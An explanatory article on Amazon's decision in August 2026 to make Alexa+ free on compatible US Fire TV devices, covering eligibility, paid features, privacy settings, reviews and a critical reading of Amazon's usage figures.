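On the day of the launch, GeekWire similarly suggested that Amazon was less interested in selling the subscription than in showing Prime members the value of what they were getting free. At $19.99, Alexa+ cost about the same as products such as ChatGPT Plus. Rausch's remarks fit this reading. He described the Prime benefit to Perez as "basically a paid tier level of access", and he told GeekWire that it was meant for people who use AI tools but can't or don't want to pay for one, such as students who switch chatbots as they reach each free version's limit.

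GeekWire also cites an estimate by Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a market research firm, that more than 200 million people in the United States have Prime. If that is roughly right, Prime covered most of the country's adults, and the February terms gave them Alexa+ on the television at no extra charge. Fire TV owners without Prime had to join it, subscribe to Alexa+ separately for more than the price of Prime, or keep the old assistant.

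### A new home screen and a new name

Amazon limited Alexa+ on the television to paying customers during this period, but it redesigned the Fire TV interface at no charge. It presented the new interface in January 2026 at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas, and began sending it to devices in the United States in February.

The redesigned Fire TV home screen has room for 20 pinned apps, up from six, according to Thurrott's *Amazon is Modernizing the Fire TV User Interface and Mobile App* (2026). Amazon moved the navigation to the top of the screen, and the new design shows titles from all the viewer's streaming apps, not only Prime Video, according to Android Central's *Amazon's big Fire TV redesign is rolling out* (2026). Holding down the Home button opens a panel of common controls, such as sound settings, cameras and lights. Amazon also rewrote much of the underlying code and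 measured speed gains of 20% to 30% in some cases on devices people already owned.

Amazon's stated reason was the time people spend looking for something to watch. Research it cited from Gracenote, a supplier of film and television data, put the American average at 12 minutes, up from 10.5 in 2023. Amazon didn't report how much the redesign reduced that time. It also cited the popularity of Alexa+, which customers apparently talked to more than 2.5 times as often as they had to the original Alexa.

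The redesigned phone app, which had mostly served as a spare remote control, now lets people browse, keep a watchlist and start a title on the television. They can add to the watchlist when they are away from the television.

Alexa+ works throughout the new interface. A viewer can ask it to add the title on the screen to a watchlist or make a picture for the screensaver. From April 2026, it could also include advertisements when a viewer asked what to watch. The interface also works without Alexa+. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon extended the redesign to Japan on 15 April, more than six months before Alexa+ arrived there. In the United States, a household without Prime could install the new home screen free and keep using the original Alexa.

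The redesign took several months to reach the whole range. It started with two sticks, the 4K Plus and the second-generation 4K Max, and one series of Amazon televisions. By May, Amazon's *Navigate the New Fire TV Experience* listed three sticks and four series of televisions, but not the Fire TV Stick 4K Select. By 22 June, all current Amazon sticks, the Fire TV Cube and Amazon's own televisions were shipping with the new interface worldwide, and Hisense televisions with Fire TV had it too.

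#### Ember and Fire TV

Amazon also renamed its televisions during these months. The name Ember first appeared on 6 January 2026, when CE Pro's *Amazon Introduces Ember Artline Lifestyle TV, Expands Ring Security Portfolio* (2026) reported the launch of the Ember Artline. The television is designed to look like a picture when not in use. It has a matte screen, a choice of ten coloured frames and more than 2,000 free works of art, and starts at $899. Its microphones can pick up a voice from across the room, so viewers can talk to Alexa+ without the remote.

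By 1 May, Amazon had extended the name to all the televisions it makes (Brown 2026, *Death of Fire TV*). PPC Land dates the change to 22 June, but that is when Amazon updated its post about the redesign.

The headlines of Brown's article and BGR's *Fire TV Is Dead* (2026) overstate the change, though both articles explain that Amazon kept the Fire TV name for the software. The Omni QLED Series that Amazon announced as a Fire TV in September 2025 is now called the Ember QLED Series, and it still runs Fire TV.

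At CES, Amazon (2026) announced that Samsung would add Alexa+ to its televisions. Those sets run Samsung's own software instead of Fire TV, so an offer limited to Fire TV doesn't cover them.

### Alexa+ on Fire TV in other countries

Amazon began releasing Alexa+ outside the United States in November 2025, starting with Canada. At first it was available on Echo devices and in the phone app. In mid-May 2026, Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches on Fire TV Devices Outside of the US* reported that it had reached Fire TV in Canada, Mexico, the UK, Italy, Spain, Germany and Austria.

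In each country, Alexa+ began with an Early Access period, when it was free for eligible customers with or without Prime. People with a compatible device could register online and wait for an invitation. After that, Prime members would keep Alexa+ at no extra cost and everyone else would have to pay. Amazon (2026) gives the dates and prices.

| Country | Early Access began | Monthly price without Prime after Early Access | On Fire TV by mid-May 2026 |
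|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 November 2025 | C$27.99 | Yes |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | 399 pesos | Yes |
| UK | 19 March 2026 | £19.99 | Yes |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | €22.99 | Yes |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 | €22.99 | Yes |
| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 | €22.99 | Yes |
| France | 26 May 2026 | €22.99 | Alexa+ not yet released |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | R$99.90, with two terabytes of photo storage | Alexa+ not yet released |

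From May, Fire TV owners without Prime could get an invitation and use Alexa+ on the television for free in London, but they still had to pay $19.99 a month in New York, although Amazon had released Alexa+ in the United States first. Amazon was treating free use as a trial, which had already ended in New York.

On 11 June 2026, Canada became the first country after the United States where Amazon ended Early Access and released Alexa+ to everyone, in English and French. Amazon (2025), in a post updated that day, set terms much like the American ones. Prime members got unlimited use, everyone got a limited text chat, and full access without Prime cost C$27.99 a month plus tax. By then, Canadians in Early Access without Prime had been able to use Alexa+ free on Fire TV for about four weeks.

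## What became free on 19 August 2026, and what did not

On 19 August 2026, Amazon began upgrading compatible Fire TV devices in the United States to Alexa+, whether or not their owners had Prime. The upgrade was automatic. Amazon said customers had no app to download or subscription to activate, and could keep using their televisions as usual. It promised "many Alexa+ features" rather than all of them, and it continued to charge for Alexa+ on Echo speakers.

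TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* (2026) explained the next day that the Standard Plan still exists at $19.99 a month, but nobody has to buy it just to talk to Alexa+ on a compatible television. The offer at first applied only to the United States, although Amazon had released Alexa+ in Australia on 6 August. Amazon's *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation of Alexa* still listed Alexa+ as free on compatible Fire TV devices in November. Quintet's *Alexa+ Is Now Free on Fire TV in Canada, No Prime Needed* (2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon had extended the offer to Canada.

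### What a viewer gets without paying

The main free feature is conversational search. A viewer can ask for historical dramas with strong female leads, or ask for a top-rated thriller and then narrow the results with "something newer" or "with a female lead".

General questions are free too. In one of Amazon's examples, the viewer asks how many films Hilary Duff has been in and then, "Is she still on tour?" To answer the second question, Alexa+ has to identify who "she" refers to and look up current information. Amazon reports that everyday requests, such as weather, recipes, sports scores and timers, are among the most popular uses of Alexa+ on Fire TV.

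Viewers can also use the television to dim compatible lights, lock the front door if it has a paired smart lock, or see live video from a camera made by Ring, Amazon's home security brand. They can change Alexa's personality as well.

Alexa+ can also move a Prime Video programme from one Fire TV to another for free, so that someone can finish a film in bed. This is less useful to households without Prime, which gained most from the offer, because they may have little to watch on Prime Video beyond what they have rented or bought. Scene search has the same drawback. Fox News lists it among the commands to try after the upgrade, but Amazon did not mention it in the August announcement.

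Everyday requests are hands-free only on the Fire TV Cube and some televisions, though Amazon describes them as "all hands-free". Owners of current Fire TV Sticks have to use the remote or, as Fox News explains, link an Echo.

Amazon also did not call the free Fire TV service unlimited, as it does the service for Prime members. In August it mentioned no limit for Fire TV, so viewers may never reach one, but it did not rule one out. The free text chat does have a limit, which Amazon has not disclosed.

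### What still needs Prime or the Standard Plan

An Echo keeps the original Alexa unless the household has Prime or the Standard Plan. The same is presumably true of Amazon's Fire tablets, because in May 2026 Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+* grouped Echo, Fire TV and Fire tablets as devices with no free Alexa+, and the August offer changed the terms only for Fire TV.

The Echo Show 15 and 21 are Echo smart displays that also run Fire TV, and Amazon's *Fire OS Overview*, a guide for app developers, counts them as Fire TV devices. But Amazon didn't name them in its August list, so a household without Prime would probably have to pay for Alexa+ on them, as on any other Echo.

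Three features on the television itself also require a plan: Alexa Routines, access to specific Ring camera moments, and advanced Home Modes.

A routine is a set of actions that the customer arranges in advance and Alexa carries out on a cue, such as a spoken phrase or the sound of snoring. A viewer can dim the lights each Friday evening by asking Alexa+, which is free, but has to pay for a routine that dims them automatically at eight. Viewers can also watch Ring cameras live for free, but have to pay to find a past recording, such as one of yesterday's delivery. Amazon says advanced Home Modes automate household devices, but doesn't explain what makes a mode advanced.

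Some coverage did not separate the free features from the paid ones. Thurrott's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free to Use on Compatible Fire TV Devices* lists household automation, live camera feeds and specific camera moments together, without mentioning that the camera moments and some of the automation need a plan. Readers could easily have concluded that everything listed was free.

The charge for routines could also take away something that households without Prime used to have for free. The original Alexa included routines without a subscription, and some of these households may have one that they start by speaking to the television. Amazon did not say in its announcement whether such a routine still works after the upgrade.

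### Which Fire TV devices qualify

Several outlets made the offer sound broader than it was. HotHardware wrote that Amazon had made Alexa+ available to "all Fire TV device owners" in the United States. *Amazon making Alexa+ free on every Fire TV, no Prime needed* (Kantra, 2026) and *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free* (Mehta, 2026) open with similar wording but later explain that only compatible devices qualify. TechRadar's headline mentions Hisense and Panasonic models, which could also mislead, because a set from either company qualifies only if it runs Fire TV and has Alexa+ built in.

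Amazon's August list covers all current-generation Fire TV Sticks, the Fire TV Cube, Ember televisions, and other makers' sets with Alexa+ built in, "including Hisense and Panasonic". For exclusions, owners have to check an Amazon help page that predates the offer, *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices*. The only Fire TV exclusion it lists is "Fire TVs with FireOS 5". Fire OS is the Android-based system on most Fire TV devices, and the developer guide gives the version for each model. Together, these sources divide Fire TV devices into three groups.

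| Status | Sticks and boxes | Televisions |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Fire TV Stick HD (2026), 4K Select, 4K Plus and current 4K Max; current Fire TV Cube | Amazon Ember sets; Hisense and Panasonic sets with Alexa+ built in |
| Unclear | Fire TV Stick (2020), Stick Lite (2020), Stick HD (2024); first versions of the Stick 4K (2018) and 4K Max (2021); earlier Cubes | TCL sets (2023 and 2025); Insignia sets (2018–2020); Hisense sets from 2022; Panasonic MX800 (2023); Amazon's own sets from 2021 to 2023 |
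| Excluded (Fire OS 5) | Fire TV Stick, first generation (2014) and second generation (2016–2019); Stick Basic Edition (2017); Fire TV boxes from 2014 and 2015 | Element 4K (2017) |

One of the included televisions is the Hisense U6QF, according to Tom's Guide's *Fire TV devices just got a major Alexa+ upgrade*.

Amazon has used the name Fire TV Stick HD for two devices, one sold in 2024 and another released in April 2026. TechRepublic notes that the newer one came with Alexa+ from the start. An owner can't tell from the name alone which group a stick belongs to.

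The middle group is uncertain because a device that Amazon hasn't excluded may still be unable to run Alexa+. In February 2026, 9to5Toys' *Alexa+ compatible Fire TV Stick streaming devices on sale from $30* reported from Amazon's listings that the Cube and only three sticks, the 4K, 4K Plus and 4K Max, worked with it. The ordinary stick from 2020 wasn't on that list, but it doesn't run Fire OS 5 either.

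TCL's position is especially uncertain. Its 2025 televisions run Fire OS 8, as Panasonic's do, but Amazon named Panasonic in August and not TCL. Amazon used the word "including", so its list may be incomplete and TCL could still be covered. Insignia televisions seem less likely to be covered, since those in Amazon's guide date from 2020 or earlier and run Fire OS 6 or 7.

Owners can find their Fire OS version under Settings > Device > Fire TV. Devices on Fire OS 5 won't get Alexa+. Devices on other versions may or may not support it, so owners can check Amazon's current list of compatible devices or test for Alexa+ by asking the television for a thriller and then for something newer.

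Even on a compatible device, Alexa+ works only with a personal account, in a supported country and language, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements*. To get Alexa+ on a television registered to a business account, someone would have to reset it and set it up again with a personal account. Amazon also suggests checking for a software update.

The table shows what this means for four US households. All of them can also use the limited text chat on a phone or computer.

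| Household | On the television | On the Echo | What $19.99 a month would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Prime; current Fire TV Stick | Alexa+ free, without the paid features | No Echo | Routines, specific Ring moments and advanced Home Modes |
| No Prime; current stick and a compatible Echo | Alexa+ free, without the paid features | Original Alexa | The same features, plus Alexa+ on the Echo |
| No Prime; second-generation stick (2016–2019) | Original Alexa | No Echo | Nothing on the television |
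| Prime; both sticks and the Echo | Full Alexa+ on the current stick, original Alexa on the old one | Alexa+ | Nothing, because Prime includes it |

If the second household links its Echo to the stick, a viewer who holds down the button on the remote gets Alexa+, while one who speaks to the Echo presumably gets the original Alexa. A request for "something newer" might then work through the remote but fail through the Echo.

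The third household would do better to buy a new stick than a subscription, because any current stick comes with free Alexa+ and a subscription would change nothing on the old one.

### Complaints about automatic upgrades

In January 2026, Android Authority reported that Amazon was automatically moving Prime members to Alexa+ and that they apparently had no way to decline beforehand. Amazon told them in its notice that they could return to the original Alexa by saying, "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus."

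PiunikaWeb (2025) described complaints from members on Reddit and Facebook that skills had stopped working and that smart home routines now needed troubleshooting. Some found that Alexa+ couldn't read Kindle books aloud, a serious loss for those who depended on the feature for accessibility. Others disliked the new voice, though some said that choosing a different one helped a lot.

Android Authority also found complaints about slower responses. One user went back to the original Alexa, was "flooded by ads", and returned to Alexa+ to escape them. Another claimed that changing the language to Canadian English made the ads stop.

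These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so they can't show how common the problems were. They also come mainly from Echo owners. Someone who only wants help finding a film won't miss Kindle reading on the television, but slow answers or a broken lighting routine would be just as irritating on Fire TV as on an Echo.

### Going back to the original Alexa

Amazon offered unhappy Prime members an exit command, but accounts differ on how many devices it affects. PiunikaWeb says to give the command once on each device. According to Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members*, it returns every device on the account to the original Alexa, though it may take several tries. Customers can also type the request in the Alexa app, and Amazon then emails them a link to upgrade again.

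In May 2026, Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* gave "End Alexa+" as the command for returning a device to the original Alexa. Amazon wrote those instructions before the free offer, for people who had Alexa+ through Prime or a subscription. The command may well work on a Fire TV with free Alexa+ too, but Amazon didn't explain in its August announcement how to switch back.

According to the same help page, customers can't deactivate the free Alexa+ text chat on the website and in the app, which gives some reason for doubt. That hardly matters on a website, which people can stop visiting, but it would matter more on a television whose owner preferred the old assistant.

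Follow-Up Mode, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word, may also stay on after a customer leaves Alexa+. Amazon turns it on for compatible Echo devices and the Alexa app when a customer joins. While it is on, Alexa can mistake a remark to somebody else in the room for a request. Customers can turn it off by saying "turn off Follow-Up Mode".

### Voice recordings and viewing data

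Because the upgrade is automatic, Fox News advises owners to check their privacy settings. These are in two places because Amazon handles what people say to Alexa separately from much of what they do on Fire TV.

Amazon receives a recording of each request, and sometimes of speech that wasn't meant as one. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, someone saying "Alexa" on television can set off a hands-free device. Software in Amazon's data centres checks again for the wake word and ends the recording if the word isn't detected.

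Hands-free Fire TV devices have a button that cuts power to their microphones and turns on a red light. The remote has its own microphone, so the viewer can still hold down its button and speak, as Amazon's *Learn to Use Alexa with Fire TV* explains.

Customers can have Amazon delete recordings and transcripts automatically after three or 18 months. They can also choose not to save recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio once it has processed the request, but still keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation.

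After a customer deletes a request, Amazon may still keep a record of what Alexa did in response and continue using systems it has already trained on the data. Amazon uses customers' interactions to train its models, and people review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of them.

Most of these rules apply to both versions of Alexa, but with Alexa+, Amazon may give skill developers relevant details from earlier conversations so that their skills can personalise responses. In Amazon's example, a customer who has discussed snorkelling gear asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Amazon may share the detail about snorkelling with the skill. Customers can manage certain skills in the Alexa app under More > Settings > Manage Alexa+ Services.

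Fire TV collects other information, including how people move around the home screen and which apps they open. The table lists the main settings, based on Amazon's *Privacy Settings FAQs for Fire TV Products, Fire TV Edition devices*, its *Manage Sharing of Viewing Information from Apps on Fire TV*, and the Alexa FAQs. All but the first are on the Fire TV itself, under Settings > Preferences > Privacy Settings.

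| Information | Setting | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings and transcripts | Alexa app: More > Alexa Privacy > Manage Your Alexa Data | How long Amazon keeps them, and whether it uses recordings to improve its services |
| Use of the device, such as moving around the home screen | Device Usage Data | Whether Amazon uses the data for customised marketing and product improvement |
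| When people open and close other companies' apps, and for how long they use them | Collect App Usage Data | Whether Amazon collects this |
| Viewing information from supported apps | Manage Sharing From Apps, on devices with a Continue Watching row | Whether all or some of the apps share it with Fire TV |
| Programmes watched through an aerial connected to the television | The same privacy menu, on televisions with Fire TV | Whether Amazon receives this |
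| The device's advertising ID | Interest-based Ads | Whether apps may use it to build advertising profiles or target ads |

Amazon still collects device usage data when the Device Usage Data setting is off, because it uses some of that data to run the device. The setting also doesn't affect what Amazon learns from Prime Video, which has its own settings.

The Alexa app has its own setting for interest-based ads, but it doesn't cover the ads Amazon shows on Fire TV, even if the viewer uses Alexa to navigate. Someone who turns off interest-based ads in the app still has to check the settings on the television. Those settings apply to one device at a time, so a family with three Fire TVs has to check each one.

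## What Amazon's usage figures and outside tests show

When Amazon made Alexa+ free on Fire TV, it said customers there have nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+ as they had with the original Alexa. It also said they pick the top recommendation, the first title Alexa+ offers in answer to a search, over 40% more. PPC Land pointed out that Amazon gave no starting level, period or method for either figure.

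Amazon's figure has no starting level, so the doubling could be large or tiny. A viewer who went from one conversation a month to two would fit it as well as one who went from ten a day to twenty. Smith, who was enthusiastic after Amazon's 2025 demonstration, wrote that she didn't usually talk to her television.

Amazon's other numbers narrow this down only a little. It reports that "millions of customers" use Alexa+ on Fire TV and have found "tens of millions" of films, shows and sports programmes with its help. If five million customers had found 50 million titles between October 2025 and August 2026, they would average ten each, or about one a month. If two million had found 90 million, they would average about one a week. In either case, people would be finding most of what they watch without Alexa+.

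Amazon's figure counts conversations, but Android Authority misread it and reported that the number of users had roughly doubled. Amazon has published no exact number of Alexa+ users on Fire TV.

It also isn't clear which version of the original Alexa Amazon used for comparison. In May 2024, more than a year before Alexa+ reached the television, Amazon began adding a language model to Fire TV's voice search. Viewers could then ask for "psychological thrillers with surprise endings", according to informitv (2024), or search by topic or quotation, according to Amazon. Gains over this improved search would be more impressive than gains over the older matching of fixed commands.

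### What "over 40% more" could mean

Amazon said customers were "picking Alexa's top recommendation for search queries over 40% more". That could mean they picked the first title in a larger share of searches, or that they picked it more times in total.

If the 40% increase is in the rate at which viewers pick the top recommendation, its effect depends on the old rate. A rise from 10% to 14% of searches would mean one extra pick in every 25 searches, and a rise from 50% to 70% would mean one extra in every five. The old rate can't have been higher than about 71%, because a 40% increase would then push it past 100%, but that still leaves a very wide range.

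If the figure is a count, the growth in conversations could explain the whole increase. Say a household had 100 conversations a year with the original Alexa, all of them searches, and picked the top recommendation 20 times. With Alexa+ it has 200 conversations, again all searches, and picks the top recommendation 28 times. The count has risen by 40%, but the share of searches in which the household picks the top recommendation has fallen from 20% to 14%, a relative fall of 30%.

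The fall would be that large only if searches grew as fast as conversations, and they may not have. Viewers often ask Fire TV about everyday things such as the weather, and Amazon reports that they are also using it more to control lights and other smart home devices. Some of the extra conversations must be about these things instead. The table shows how much the size of the fall depends on the growth in searches.

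| Growth in searches | Change in top picks per search, if picks rose by 40% in number |
|---|---|
| 20% | Up about 17% |
| 40% | None |
| 60% | Down about 13% |
| 100% | Down 30% |

Amazon probably meant a rate, since it offered the figure as evidence that recommendations "have gotten smarter", and a count wouldn't support that. PPC Land also treats it as a rate, but the wording could mean either. If searches doubled, a 40% higher rate would mean 2.8 times as many top picks as before, compared with 1.4 times if the figure is a count.

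A higher rate could have causes other than better recommendations, such as a shorter list. Viewers choosing at random would pick the first of ten titles 10% of the time and the first of five 20% of the time, so Amazon could double the rate by halving the list. PPC Land describes Alexa+ as offering two or three spoken titles in place of a grid. It also cites research by Workflow Labs, which found that Amazon's shopping assistant cut a page of roughly 50 products to about five recommendations. Amazon hasn't published how many titles the original Alexa and Alexa+ typically show on Fire TV.

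Alexa+ could also have raised the rate just by recognising titles better, if Amazon included searches for a particular film. When someone asks for *Project Hail Mary* by name, picking the right first result has little to do with taste.

The rate also depends on how Amazon counts follow-up questions. A viewer might ask for a top-rated thriller, then "something newer", then "with a female lead", and pick the first title on the third list. That is one success in one conversation, or one in three queries. If Amazon counted queries, a 40% rise would be a better result than it looks, because every refinement lowers the rate.

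### Earlier claims about use

Amazon had made similar claims before August, usually with larger numbers.

| Amazon's publication | Claim, compared with the original Alexa | Where Amazon measured it |
|---|---|---|
| General US release, February 2026 | Customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much "overall" | Apparently all devices, the app and the website |
| Fire TV redesign post, updated June 2026 | Customers talk to Alexa+ "more than 2.5 times more often" | Not stated |
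| Free Fire TV offer, August 2026 | Customers have nearly twice as many conversations | Fire TV |

These probably measure different things. In Amazon's February post, "overall" suggests a total that includes Echo speakers and typed chats. Amazon's redesign post gives its claim as a reason for improving Fire TV, but the sentence doesn't limit it to television. The units also differ. A viewer who asks for a thriller and refines the request twice has talked to Alexa three times but may have had only one conversation.

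The two figures for Alexa+ on Fire TV, 2.5 times the old level and less than twice, therefore don't show that use fell. Gadget Review's *Alexa+ Just Launched for Everyone in the U.S* gives two to three times as many conversations, three times as many purchases and five times as many recipe requests. Use can grow unevenly across tasks, so recipe requests could increase fivefold while film searches barely changed.

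### Other reasons why people might talk to Alexa+ more

The first people to try Alexa+ had asked for it. Tens of millions joined Early Access, and many presumably already liked talking to Alexa or were curious about AI. Amazon's phrase "as they did with the original Alexa" suggests that it compared the same customers before and after they switched to Alexa+. That would avoid comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, but enthusiasts may still increase their use more than other people would.

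The average could also fall because less eager users join later. If early users talk to Alexa+ 2.5 times as much as they did to the original, and an equally large group with the same previous usage joins later and talks to it 1.4 times as much, the average is 1.95 times, or "nearly twice", although nobody has cut back. The automatic upgrades of Prime members that Android Authority reported in January 2026 may have had this effect. The figures might also leave out people who disliked the change and went back to the original. Gadget Review writes that few people do so, but gives no number.

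Amazon published both Fire TV figures on the day the free offer began, so they don't cover use by households that got Alexa+ through the offer. Those households may be less keen than those that joined Early Access.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2026 that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping, the company's AI shopping assistant, spend 40% more per order than those who don't, according to Retail Dive (2026). He also said that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at a rate nearly 25% higher. These comparisons don't show that the assistants caused the differences, because people planning a large purchase have more reason to consult a shopping assistant, and people who already use Amazon a lot are more likely both to try Alexa+ and to join Prime.

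Novelty probably contributes too. People try things out for a few weeks when they get a new assistant or a new television, and some households first got Alexa+ on a new television. The redesigned home screen might have raised or lowered use, because it gives people more places to use Alexa+ but also makes it easier to browse without it.

Finally, people talk more to an assistant that gets things wrong. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue describes ordering from a Thai restaurant that was on both Grubhub and Uber Eats. Alexa+ asked which he preferred, and he had to answer "Grubhub" four times before it accepted the choice. If Amazon counts each exchange, this session would look busy and successful. If it counts whole conversations, the repetition makes no difference, but a customer who gives up and tries again an hour later still adds a second conversation.

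### What reviewers found

Most published reviews concern Echo speakers and displays, so there is little independent evidence about Alexa+ on a television. Smith saw a demonstration but didn't test it at home. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge tried a Fire TV, but in 2024, when it had the earlier AI search. In *Alexa's Questionable AI Upgrade*, Siegler quotes her verdict that it showed promise but was "just not reliable enough to be all that useful".

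Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) is the review most relevant to television. Daniel Wroclawski used Alexa+ at home from October 2025, mainly on an Echo Show 15, a kitchen display with Fire TV built in. He found it much better than the original Alexa at understanding people. It turned on the bathroom fan when he remarked that the room was damp, and it understood his five-year-old despite pauses and repeated words, which the old Alexa had regularly failed to handle. With the better assistant, he began talking to his Echo speakers much more often.

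Wroclawski also found that Alexa+ gave the wrong day for a snowstorm and got both addresses wrong when he ordered an Uber. It recalled his mother's apple pie recipe perfectly, but two weeks later it needed extra prompting to find it. He didn't report testing its film suggestions.

Pogue tested Alexa+ on an 11-inch Echo Show in the summer of 2026. When he asked for a documentary, its suggestions included *Michael*, a drama about Michael Jackson. He asked where a viewer might know Ryan Gosling from, and it listed four productions that Gosling was not in, including *Mamma Mia* and *Outlander*. When he asked for a video about bicycle valves, it showed him three about the Iran war. It played Prime Video titles without trouble when he asked for them by name.

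Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it got about half of them right. That is a poor result, especially as many of the tasks came from Amazon's own list of things to try, but it doesn't mean that half of an ordinary household's requests would fail. The list includes ambitious features, such as making a podcast, that few people would use every day, while the calendar commands worked every time. Some failures had a cause outside the language model. For example, Alexa+ kept playing the wrong jazz because it mistakenly treated Pogue's Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for particular songs. Its replies never mentioned this, and it once announced "Take Five" while playing something else.

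Amazon told Pogue that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having" and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

#### Speed

Futurism relayed a 2025 review in which many requests took up to 15 seconds and even a weather report could take more than ten. In June 2026, after Alexa+ had reached Italy, Moauro's *Alexa+ alla prova* (2026) still called speed its weak point. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* also reported that some users complained of lag, though others thought the new assistant was more capable. These accounts come from different countries and probably different devices, so they can't show whether Alexa+ has become faster.

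A slow answer may not matter much when someone is choosing a film. Three 15-second replies would take 45 seconds, while Gracenote found that Americans spend an average of 12 minutes on each search. Waiting 15 seconds for the volume to go down would be maddening.

#### Reliability

Some of the harshest reviews criticized how Alexa+ handled simple requests. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* found the conversation more fluid but thought Alexa+ too buggy to recommend, and 9to5Mac notes that even basic commands failed. Siegler quotes another reviewer who, after months in Early Access, found it not yet good enough as a smart home controller, a personal assistant or a rival to ChatGPT. Del Rey (2025) called it "pretty good" but stressed that this was a first impression, not a formal review.

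Those three wrote about early versions, but the complaint has persisted. In November 2026 Martin Thalberg, a longtime Alexa user with several Echo devices, explained in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* why he had switched Alexa+ off after a week. He had valued the old assistant for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio, and he thought Amazon had spoiled what used to work.

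Alexa+ may work better on Fire TV than it did in Thalberg's house. Reviewers mostly praise how well it understands loose requests and criticise how it carries them out, and a film search depends heavily on understanding the request. A bad suggestion also wastes only a few seconds of the viewer's time. Amazon's claim of better recommendations is therefore plausible, but none of these reviewers compared Alexa+ with the original Alexa on the same film searches.

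### The pull of the first title

People tend to choose whatever comes first in a list, so advertisers value that position. Eye-tracking studies and search-click records have documented this tendency since at least 2005, according to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), a study of how people and AI agents choose songs.

That experiment shows how to separate the effect of position from that of quality. In one condition, participants saw 48 songs in random order, without being influenced by other people's choices. A good song was as likely to appear at the bottom as at the top, so any extra choices near the top came from position. The researchers infer that when popular songs came first, position affected people much more than it affected AI agents, though they want a further experiment to confirm this.

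On Fire TV, Alexa tries to put the best title first, so a viewer who picks it may be responding to the film, its place in the list, or both. Position also influenced choices with the original Alexa, so it can explain a 40% rise only if its effect grew stronger. A shorter list might strengthen it, as might naming one film aloud and leaving the others on the screen.

Voice assistants can go further and make the choice for the customer. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022), researchers asked the original Alexa to buy products using 1,000 searches. Alexa would select one product, briefly explain why and add the product to the shopping cart. For 662 of the searches, the explanation was that the product was "Amazon's Choice", a label for well-priced, highly rated goods that are ready to ship. A customer might accept the product because they liked it or because they didn't want to look through the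 alternatives.

### How to find out whether Alexa+ helps

Amazon could settle this with a randomised comparison, and it may well have run one privately. It would take households that have compatible Fire TVs but have never asked for Alexa+, and randomly assign them either to get it or to keep the original Alexa for six months. Both groups would have the same home screen. Random assignment would mean that enthusiasm, new televisions and the time of year affected both groups about equally.

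The main measure would be how long viewers spend looking before they start something they watch most of. This would have to include time spent scrolling, or Alexa+ would score well for quick answers that viewers ignored. Evenings when viewers gave up would have to count as failures, since leaving them out would make an assistant that drove people away look better than it was. Amazon could also ask some viewers the next day whether they had liked what they watched, because people sometimes finish films they don't enjoy.

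Households that switched back to the original Alexa would stay in the Alexa+ group for the analysis. Otherwise, Amazon would be comparing everyone in one group with only the satisfied members of the other. Amazon could also report the last three months separately, since the novelty would have worn off by then.

The test wouldn't need to be large by Amazon's standards. Suppose that searches take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of another 12. With one search from each household and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute saving would take

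2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² ÷ 1² ≈ 2,260

households in each group. The standard deviation is a guess, but even if it were twice as large, about 9,000 households per group would be enough.

To measure how much being listed first affects viewers' choices, Amazon could also swap the top two recommendations in a small, random share of searches. The recommendation itself would explain the choices if viewers still picked the film Alexa had meant to put first, and position would explain them if viewers picked whichever film was now at the top.

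## Why Amazon may have dropped the charge on televisions

In its August announcement, Amazon gave no commercial reason for making Alexa+ free on Fire TV. It described the benefits to viewers, but those had been much the same in February, when it chose to charge for them. Amazon may have wanted to keep up with Google, sell more advertising, attract new Prime members, or all three, and falling costs may have made the decision easier.

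The offer changed little for most Prime members, who already had Alexa+ on the television, so Amazon stood to gain mainly from households without Prime. It may also have reached members who had never turned on Alexa+, because the August upgrade needed no activation. Amazon explained on a May 2026 help page that people who joined Prime "through Alexa channels" got Alexa+ automatically, while those who joined through other Amazon services had to activate it separately.

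### What the free offer costs Amazon

Amazon probably lost little subscription income, since few people had reason to subscribe to Alexa+ alone instead of Prime, and anyone who wanted Alexa+ on an Echo still had to pay after August. But Amazon now has to run the assistant for people who pay nothing, and the expense grows as they use it more.

Amazon hasn't published what Alexa+ costs to run, so this rough calculation uses invented figures for usage and token prices. Suppose a household makes 1,000 requests a year, or about 20 a week, and the models process 5,000 tokens for each one, mostly in the prompt. That comes to 5 million tokens a year, which would cost Amazon $5 at $1 per million tokens, or $1 at 20 cents per million. At the higher price, five million such households would cost $25 million a year, or about 0.01% of the $220 billion that Amazon planned to spend in 2026 on data centres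 and other capital projects.

Alexa+ had probably become cheaper to run since Amazon set its prices in February. Models of a given ability tend to get cheaper to run over time, and Amazon had been trying to cut its costs by relying more on its own models and on caching. This may help explain why Amazon made the change in August, but not why it chose televisions, since requests to an Echo would have become cheaper too.

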